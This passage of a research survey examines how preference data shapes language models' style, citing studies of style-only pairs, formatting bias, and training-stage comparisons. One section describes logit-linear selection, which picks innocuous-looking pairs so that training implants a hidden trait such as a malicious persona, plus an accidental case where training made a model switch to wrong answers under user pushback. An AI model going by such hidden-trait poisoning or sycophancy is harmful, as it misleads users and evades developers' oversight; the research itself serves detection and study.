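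The revisions weren't especially small either. On average, a revision and its original shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two of Llama's own responses to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to improve clarity and engagement as well as correctness, so it also changed the style. Because it wrote every winner, any habit it added to the revisions predicted the label perfectly. DPO on the revisions lengthened Llama's answers by 966 characters, compared with 341 for DPO on judged pairs of its own responses.

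### Wanted differences as a share of all differences

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turn the same intuition into a score for each pair:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

The numerator measures wanted differences by the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores. In the denominator, $e$ is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. A pair scores high when a small change in the text brings a large gain in reward.

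Across training runs, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the model's improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward difference alone, and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. Datasets whose paired texts were more similar therefore tended to have better results, even without taking reward into account. Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to choose pairs from existing pools of responses. For Llama-3.2-1B, this gave better results in all three settings they tried than choosing pairs by reward or pairing one response from each of two models.

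But the formula relies on the reward model to identify which differences are wanted. Suppose a reward model scores the formal rice answer 0.5 higher than the other because of its tone. Both answers are short, so let $e$ be 20 and $p$ be 5, which gives a DCRM of 0.0047. A second pair has one accurate answer and one inaccurate one, with a reward difference of 2, an edit distance of 300 and a $p$ of 50. Its DCRM is 0.0011. The style-only pair's DCRM is about four times as high, so a developer who selects pairs this way would choose ones that teach whatever styles the reward model scores highly.

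The pair with the formal rice answer would train formality efficiently. In an ordinary pair, accuracy can explain the label. Once the model gives the accurate answer a margin of 3, the training loss updates the weights with a strength of only 0.05, and little of that update goes to the weight on formality. In a style-only pair, accuracy can't lower the loss, so the update starts at a strength of 0.5 and goes entirely into the wording. CLAIR's pairs are good for training correctness because the responses differ in little else, and style-only pairs are good for training style for the same reason, whether or not the label is meaningful.

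Huang and Goyal also kept the texts the same and changed only the labels. Each pair had one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. In one version, a reward model chose the winner, and it picked Gemma's response about 70% of the time. In the other, Gemma's response was always labeled the winner because Gemma is the stronger model. Training on the reward model's labels raised Llama-3.2-1B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.2% to 20.0%, while training on the fixed labels lowered it to 10.3%.

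Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and Huang and Goyal found that the models trained with fixed labels picked up such differences in style. The theory predicts this, because Gemma's habits predict every label if it always wins, whereas the model has to use the individual responses to do better if Gemma wins 70% of the time. The damage to quality was less consistent than the result for Llama-3.2 suggests. The fixed labels lowered three of four scores for each of the two Llama models in the main comparison, but the score that did not fall came from a different test for each model.

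### A few dozen pairs about lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how many style-only pairs it takes to bias a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback pairs that had clear differences in quality and removed those containing bold text or lists. Then they added pairs in which the winner had the formatting and the loser was the same response without it. They tested the reward model on 200 more such pairs for each format and counted how often it scored the formatted version higher, counting each tie as half.

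| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

(Each column comes from separate reward models, trained with added pairs of that format only.)

The base data had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, which seem to have removed a little over half. So 0.14% is between 40 and 100 pairs, and that was enough to shift the preference for lists by twenty points. With 200 test pairs the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the first shift for bold could be chance, but the twenty-point shift for lists could not.

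A small number of pairs can have this effect because their labels all agree and, after the deletions, no other pair in the data provides evidence about lists. Real raters are less consistent. If they favour a style 52.4% of the time, 100 style-only pairs contain about five more labels for it than against it. Such pairs would have to make up roughly 15% of the dataset to match the surplus from 0.7% with unanimous labels. Even then, the preference learned would be weaker because the labels are mixed. As in the earlier rewriting tests, the win rates in the table don't measure how strong a preference is.

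Zhang and colleagues also compared training runs with no added pairs. When they trained on all the UltraFeedback pairs, the reward model preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. When they first removed every pair containing bold text or lists, the figures were 49.0% and 52.5%. Both runs started from the same model, so the preference must have come from the preference data. Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of the responses, so even a rare style can clearly affect the reward model.

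(The filtered runs give 57.5% for bold in one place and 49.0% in another, for what appears to be the same filter. Zhang and colleagues cite the first figure as evidence that filtering leaves some bias behind. The second suggests that it may be variation between runs.)

They then used the biased reward models to train language models. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used more bold text and more lists, and the increase depended on which bias the reward model had. But both also increased with the reward model trained without any formatted pairs. That model may have scored formatted answers higher because they were better in other ways, so only the differences in results between the reward models can be attributed to the added pairs.

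Repeated training had a larger effect. A single round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and two further rounds, each with fresh responses from the latest model, raised it well above that. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a model that writes new responses can discover which ones the reward model scores highly. They also replaced the reference model after each round, which probably contributed by letting the same preference compound. Reinforcement learning also produced more formatting than a single run of DPO, but its penalty coefficient started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, so the comparison partly reflects a weaker constraint to stay close to the starting model.

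### Raters from different countries

In these experiments, researchers or AI models decided the labels. To study shared taste among human raters, one would want to train the same model on labels from different groups and compare the results. The closest attempt is a small, informal experiment described only in a forum report. It used about 600 preference pairs each from raters in the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. The pairs came from PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings from many countries, and only from conversations without a political or moral theme. The experiment then trained a separate version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on each country's pairs, using DPO with a beta of 0.1.

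The US and UK versions generated 290 responses to 30 neutral prompts. Across 22 style features, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two versions was 0.147, where zero means identical distributions. They differed most in length and use of digits. The US version used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, while the UK version used more question marks. A classifier given only the 22 features identified the correct country 52.7% of the time, with a spread of 9.6 points between test rounds.

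I would expect numbers like these if the raters' country made no difference at all.

Three of the 22 features had a 95% interval that excluded zero. If the features were independent, three or more would do so by chance about one time in ten. Sorting two samples of about 145 responses each into 50 bins can give a divergence of around 0.1 even when both samples come from the same source. Because 150 of the 290 responses came from the US version, a classifier that always predicted "US" would have been right 51.7% of the time.

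The same four models also answered survey questions on social and political topics, and none of them matched the opinions of its own country reliably better than those of the other three. This is weak evidence against the transfer of opinions, because 600 pairs may be too few to change the models' answers. With one run per country, a difference between the US and UK versions could come from the random order of the training data. The raters also held their own conversations, so the groups differed in their questions as well as their taste. The design lacks an easy control, which is to train two models on separate halves of the US raters and measure how much they differ when nationality is the same.

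### Pairs selected for a hidden instruction

A lean can be invisible in every single pair and still change a model. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, demonstrate this with a method called logit-linear selection. They write an instruction such as "respond in Spanish" and ask how much it would raise a model's preference for the response that already won. For a prompt $x$ and an instruction $s$, the score of a pair is

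$$w = \log\frac{P(y_w \mid s, x)}{P(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y_l \mid s, x)}{P(y_l \mid x)}$$

The score $w$ compares how much an instruction changes the probability of each response in a pair, and equals the log of the ratio of the two changes. Suppose the pair is a formal and a casual answer about rice, and the instruction is to write formally. It might make the formal answer eight times as probable and the casual one half as probable, so $w$ is $\log 16$, or 2.77. An instruction to love owls has almost nothing to do with rice, but it will still shift the two probabilities slightly, perhaps by factors of 1.05 and 0.98, which gives a score of 0.07. In practice, the score is divided by the length of the responses.

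The method keeps only the pairs with the highest scores, without changing any text or labels. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, yet a model trained on them with DPO behaves as if it had been given that instruction. One model began to answer in Spanish although the dataset contained no Spanish. Others expressed a fondness for an animal or adopted the persona of an evil ruler.

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this by approximating the log-probability of a response under an instruction as the product of two vectors, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and response. Every pair then points slightly towards or away from any given instruction. Suppose each pair moves the model by one unit, with 0.01 units towards the trait and the rest in a random direction. After 100 pairs, the random movements add up to about 10 units and the movement towards the trait to 1. After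 25,000 pairs, the movement towards the trait has reached 250 units, but the random movements add up to only about 158 because they partly cancel.

The effect also appears when one model scores the pairs and a model from a different family trains on them. In earlier work on number sequences, by contrast, Anthropic found that a trait did not pass reliably between models with different starting points. The selected preference pairs must therefore contain something that many models respond to in the same way. Lecture notes from MIT suggest that such data amplify tendencies a model already has. That would fit a trait like formality, since every large model can already write formally.

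In a September 2026 follow-up, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts work backwards from the pairs to the instruction. They selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for either sycophancy or malice, then looked for the instruction that would lower the DPO loss on those pairs with the model's weights fixed. Their method first adjusts a string of artificial token vectors, then prompts the same model to put them into words, and keeps the wordings that lower the loss most.

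Hu and colleagues tried five models, and for almost all of them, at least one of three attempts produced a text from which another AI model could often name the trait. One of the texts recovered from the malice data begins "Imagine you're a malevolent AI." On randomly chosen pairs, the method returned generic instructions. It also makes things up, and one text recovered from the sycophancy data includes an unrelated warning about carbs. A developer could run the method on ordinary preference data to see whether it returns something like "write formally." But Hu and colleagues studied only datasets built to contain an effect, and the method might miss a weaker one.

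### From deliberate selection to an accidental lean

Nobody selects real preference data this way. If the scores follow a bell curve, keeping the top 25,000 of 740,000 pairs gives an average score about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. If raters instead labeled all 740,000 pairs and sided with the hidden instruction 52.4% of the time, the average lean per pair would be only 0.04 standard deviations, less than one-fiftieth as large.

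But the full dataset has thirty times as many pairs, so its weak lean adds up to about half of what the selected pairs carry. This estimate applies only to the first steps of training, before the margins grow, and in the full dataset the lean competes with everything else the model learns from the labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also describes the settings used for logit-linear selection as aggressive, with a low beta and a high learning rate. Still, a small lean can't be dismissed just because it is hard to see in any one pair.

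Blank and colleagues found an accidental case in the training of OLMo 3, an open model. They asked factual questions that the model could answer and then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards, although the data contained no examples of this behaviour. When exactly one of two responses endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time, so the visible content favoured the opposite behaviour.

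The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. In half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a very small one wrote every rejected response, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. Training on the same texts with the chosen and rejected labels swapped reduced this to 0.6%. Across 15 runs with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

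The signal was spread across many pairs. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the behaviour, and about 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce it in full. When the pairs came from a pool of 23 models and GPT-4.1 picked the winners, the effect was less than half that of the full data. Raters who compare varied responses produce something more like the pooled data, because no single author's habits are always preferred. The raters' own taste can still influence the trained model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that a judge model's preference could pass to another model through the judge's choices alone, even though that other model had written all the responses.

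Sycophancy is not a style, and neither experiment used human raters, but the mechanism carries over to register. Register should be easier to transmit than sycophancy or a preference for owls, because a formal answer differs from a casual one in nearly every sentence. Each label on such a pair therefore carries a large part of the signal rather than a trace of it.

### Training on the first half of each response

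Much of what a model learns from a pair may come from the openings of the two responses. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both responses in each pair after a fixed share of their tokens and trained reward models on the truncated pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for two of their datasets.

| Share of each response kept | Skywork data | RLHFlow data |
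|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 66.0% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| 33% | – | 62.4% |
| 25% | 69.9% | – |

A reward model trained on only the first half of each response did at least as well as one trained on full responses. DPO also worked about as well on shortened responses as on full ones. Qi and colleagues conclude that the preference signal is mostly in the early tokens, and warn that training on those tokens may improve test scores without bringing a model closer to what people value.

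Style is one possible reason. A reader can tell from "Yep!" that an answer is casual, and the rest of the text adds little to that judgment. But an opening often reveals content too. In the paper's example, one response starts by stating that 9.9 is greater than 9.11 and the other starts with the reverse, so the first sentence shows which is right. Cutting both responses by the same percentage also leaves the longer one longer. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the early signal is style.

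A signal concentrated early in the response fits the way people read, since the PreferRead participants skipped more words towards the end. The trained models also changed most where the signal was. Qi and colleagues found that a DPO model differed from its starting model mainly in the first tokens of an answer, and less and less after that. For register, a small change at the start could be enough, because a model that has opened with "Yep!" will tend to continue in the same tone even if training hasn't changed how it writes the rest. Researchers could check this by having the DPO model write the first few words and the starting model write the rest, then asking people to rate how formal the whole answer sounds.

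## Register in released models before and after preference training

Some reward models in the rewriting tests gave harder, colder prose higher scores, but nobody checked whether a language model trained on such scores writes that way. Several developers publish both the base model and the finished assistant, so linguists can check this indirectly by comparing each with human writing.

### Continuing human texts in the same register

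In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested how well 16 models keep to a given style. They gave the models the first 500 words of texts from BE21, a corpus of contemporary British English, and used Biber's six dimensions to compare each continuation with what the human author had written next. The first dimension is the contrast between involved and informational writing described earlier.

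Human writers don't keep to one register either. On average, the second parts of the texts were 1.5 points more informational than the first parts. The benchmark therefore divides a model's average shift on a dimension by the standard error of the shift within human texts:

$$b = \frac{\text{mean}\,(v_{\text{human, part 2}} - v_{\text{model}})}{\text{SE}\,(v_{\text{human, part 2}} - v_{\text{human, part 1}})}$$

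Here $v$ is a text's score on the dimension. A standard error shrinks as a corpus grows, so four times as many texts would double $b$ even if the model's writing stayed the same. Values of $b$ are therefore better for ranking models on one corpus than for comparing corpora.

In English, most models' continuations differed from the human originals in the same ways. They were more informational, and they spelled out references where the human authors relied more on words such as "here" and "later". They were also less abstract in Biber's technical sense, which depends largely on passives. Narrative style changed little.

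The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best overall score, with a shift about as large as the one between the two parts of a human text. OpenAI's davinci-002, the oldest base model in the test, did very well on explicit reference, where most others failed. The instruction-tuned version of Llama failed completely on some texts, and those continuations all scored around −30 on the first dimension. Academic prose averaged about −15 in Biber's original study, so the continuations were probably malformed and not just formal.

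Milička and colleagues also compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a version that simply continues text. Their writing differed mainly in fiction, such as humour, mystery and romance, and was much the same in news and academic prose. An average over all genres would have hidden this difference. But the text-continuing version had also been trained with human feedback, so the comparison can't show what that training added.

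The models did worse in Czech, where the best score was close to the worst English scores. The researchers couldn't properly repeat the comparison of base and tuned models because neither davinci-002 nor Llama wrote usable Czech.

Changing only the prompt had a surprisingly large effect on GPT-3.5's English style. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short request to continue the text. Prompting may therefore account for some of the difference in the main comparison, where the base models received only the text and the tuned models also received an instruction.

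### Dense prose with few passives

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, with 8,290 English texts ranging from academic articles to television scripts. They asked six models to continue each text for 500 words in the same style, tone and diction. The table shows some of the largest differences for GPT-4o. As in the dialect tests, an effect size of 0.8 is large.

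| Feature | GPT-4o's rate relative to the human rate | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
| "That" clauses as subjects | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
| Nominalisations | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Phrases joined by words such as "and" | 1.9 times | 0.81 |

A present participial clause is a phrase such as "leaning on his agility", which GPT-4o used to describe a wrestler. A nominalisation is a noun made from a verb or adjective, such as "development". The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 also overused both, while the base versions were close to the human rates. The models with 8 and 70 billion parameters wrote similarly.

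Vocabulary changed too. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, although few of the genres call for it. Base Llama's word choice was much closer to the human authors'.

This register is dense but not simply formal. Formal prose typically uses both nominalisations and passives without an agent, such as "the samples were heated", but GPT-4o used these passives about half as often as people did. That fits the drift away from abstract style in the British texts. If training had rewarded formality as a whole, we would expect more passives too. However, style guides often discourage the passive, so raters could like formal wording and still penalise passives.

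Tuned models also apply this style when they revise other people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models that revised people's essays cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjective use by 57% to 90%. When asked for minimal edits, they still removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns. Human revisers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

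### What a base-to-final comparison mixes together

Developers usually turn a base model into a released assistant through supervised fine-tuning, preference training, safety training and often reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Suppose a finished model uses twice as many nominalisations as its base model. Fine-tuning may have doubled them while preference training did nothing, or fine-tuning may have tripled them before preference training cut them by a third. Comparing the base and finished models would give the same result in both cases. Reinhart and colleagues suspect differences in tuning, including in how people rated responses, but say they can't determine the cause because companies don't publicly document the process.

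Differences in prompt format can also confound comparisons between base and finished models. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* had both kinds of model continue the same human texts at similar lengths. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the finished models' texts and 9.2% of the base models', but the finished models had received the opening in a chat format. When both were given the same plain prompt, the detection rate was still higher for the finished model, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. Training therefore changed the style of all three, though the detector probably learned mostly from chatbots' output and may be worse at recognising text from a base model.

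*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older base models with newer instruction-tuned ones, so any difference could also come from newer training text or a different architecture.

Base models also have stylistic habits. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), the base version of OLMo-1B, a small open model, differed significantly from human text on 18 of 24 features, and the instruction-tuned version on 22. The average deviation was 808% for the base version and 10,460% for the tuned version. But most of the tuned version's average comes from headings, which it used about 2,000 times as often as people did. If the average covers all 24 features, headings contribute about 8,700 of the 10,460 points, so the average is a poor measure of register.

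### Style after each stage of training

Using intermediate versions of open models avoids part of this problem. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of OLMo 32B continue 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*. They represented each continuation's style as a vector and measured how far the model's vectors were from those of the human continuations.

| Version | Distance from human style | Variation between stories (human = 1) |
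|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 |

DPO moved the fine-tuned model further from human style and reduced the variation between stories by about 40%. This comparison gives the clearest evidence about preference training because the prompt stayed the same, whereas the earlier step from the base model to the fine-tuned model also changed the prompt from plain text to a chat format. Reinforcement learning after DPO changed little.

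Li and colleagues also had each version continue the same opening five times. The continuations varied in style 83% as much as the base model's after fine-tuning, and roughly 40% as much after DPO. DPO therefore removed most of the variation between attempts at the same story, whereas fine-tuning had removed most of the variation between different stories, which was excessive in the base model.

The finished model also adapted its style less to the source. Human continuations of *New Yorker* stories differed clearly in style from human continuations of stories from an amateur website and a writing workshop, by a distance of up to 0.61. The largest distance between the model's continuations of the same three sources was 0.01. This looks like a loss of register, since the model wrote in nearly the same way whatever the register of the opening.

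The distance between style vectors doesn't show whether a text is more formal, but an emotion classifier gives some evidence about tone. It labelled about 13% of the base model's sentences neutral, compared with 29% of the human authors' and 45% of the finished model's. Sentences expressing conflict fell from about 47% in the base model to 7.5% in the finished model, compared with 20% for the human authors. Training took the model's tone from more dramatic than the human authors' to flatter than theirs.

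In other measurements, more of the change comes from fine-tuning. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) had models write stories from ten prompts, then used a base model from another family to measure how predictable each story was. Compared with its stories before fine-tuning, Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising per word fragment after fine-tuning and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2, the two figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. DPO didn't make the stories more predictable to the outside model, which it would be expected to do if raters' preference for familiar text were driving the change.

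DPO made the stories more distinctive. OLMo-2's final model predicted the fine-tuned version's stories slightly better than its base model did (by 0.12 on a logarithmic scale) and the DPO version's stories much better (by 0.57). Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the final model is very similar to the DPO version and any model gives a high probability to text like its own.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* helps explain how both results can hold. It compared two open training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage. During DPO, the two models' answers became more alike in content, with the distance between them falling from 0.252 to 0.172. But by the end of training, the models differed more in how they opened and closed answers and in whether they used headings than they had after fine-tuning. Most of these conventions had appeared during fine-tuning,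 and later training strengthened some and weakened others.

The same researchers followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. If a preference shared by most raters had shaped all five, their styles should have converged. Differences in the use of lists shrank by 40%, which fits the strong preference for lists that people and reward models both showed in the rewriting tests, but differences in closing phrases grew by 169%. The models also changed in size and architecture over those years, and models trained on each other's output would converge in style even without a shared preference among raters.

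The preference labels in these open pipelines came largely from AI judges or from a rule that the larger model's response wins, so the DPO stage can't show what human raters would have taught the model.

### The Llama 4 model in Chatbot Arena

At least one developer appears to have tuned a large model for human votes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high Chatbot Arena score from what it called an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second. When Chatbot Arena tested the released version a few days later, it ranked 32nd.

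LMArena, which ran the site, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoticons. Users soon noticed that the released version lacked this expressive style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena added the released version to its site and changed its leaderboard policies. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that the experimental version was optimised for chat and that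 it tests several versions.

Adjusting for length and formatting moved the experimental model only from second place to fifth. A later Arena analysis that also adjusted for tone and emojis lowered its rank too. Both drops were far smaller than the thirty-place gap between the experimental and released versions. The experimental model may have given better answers in conversation, or voters may have liked something about its style that the regression didn't measure. Neighbouring models often had nearly equal scores, so the gap in quality may also be smaller than the ranks suggest.

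The experimental model was chatty and enthusiastic, whereas the tuned models in the linguistic studies wrote dense, impersonal prose. This suggests that preference training needn't make a model more formal, and that the result probably depends on who chooses between responses and in what setting. However, Meta did not explain how it had customised the model. It may have trained on votes, used a reward model or written different instructions.

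### OpenAI's search for the source of a habit

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a smaller habit to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in playful metaphors. "Nerdy", a personality that users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common there as in other responses.

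The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which partly explains the difference. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Developers applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the words also became more common without those instructions, at nearly the same relative rate.

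Model-written answers from this training could then become examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. Someone comparing training stages could easily have attributed the habit to fine-tuning, although a reward had encouraged it earlier.

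This evidence is more direct than anything outsiders could have gathered, because connecting the habit to a likely cause required the reward scores and training data. ChatGPT's traffic made a change in a rare word easy to detect, and the concentration in one personality narrowed the search. The case concerns a few words and a reward for a personality, not human choices between formal and casual answers. OpenAI does not report training an otherwise identical model without the reward, so the size of the reward's effect is unknown. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.
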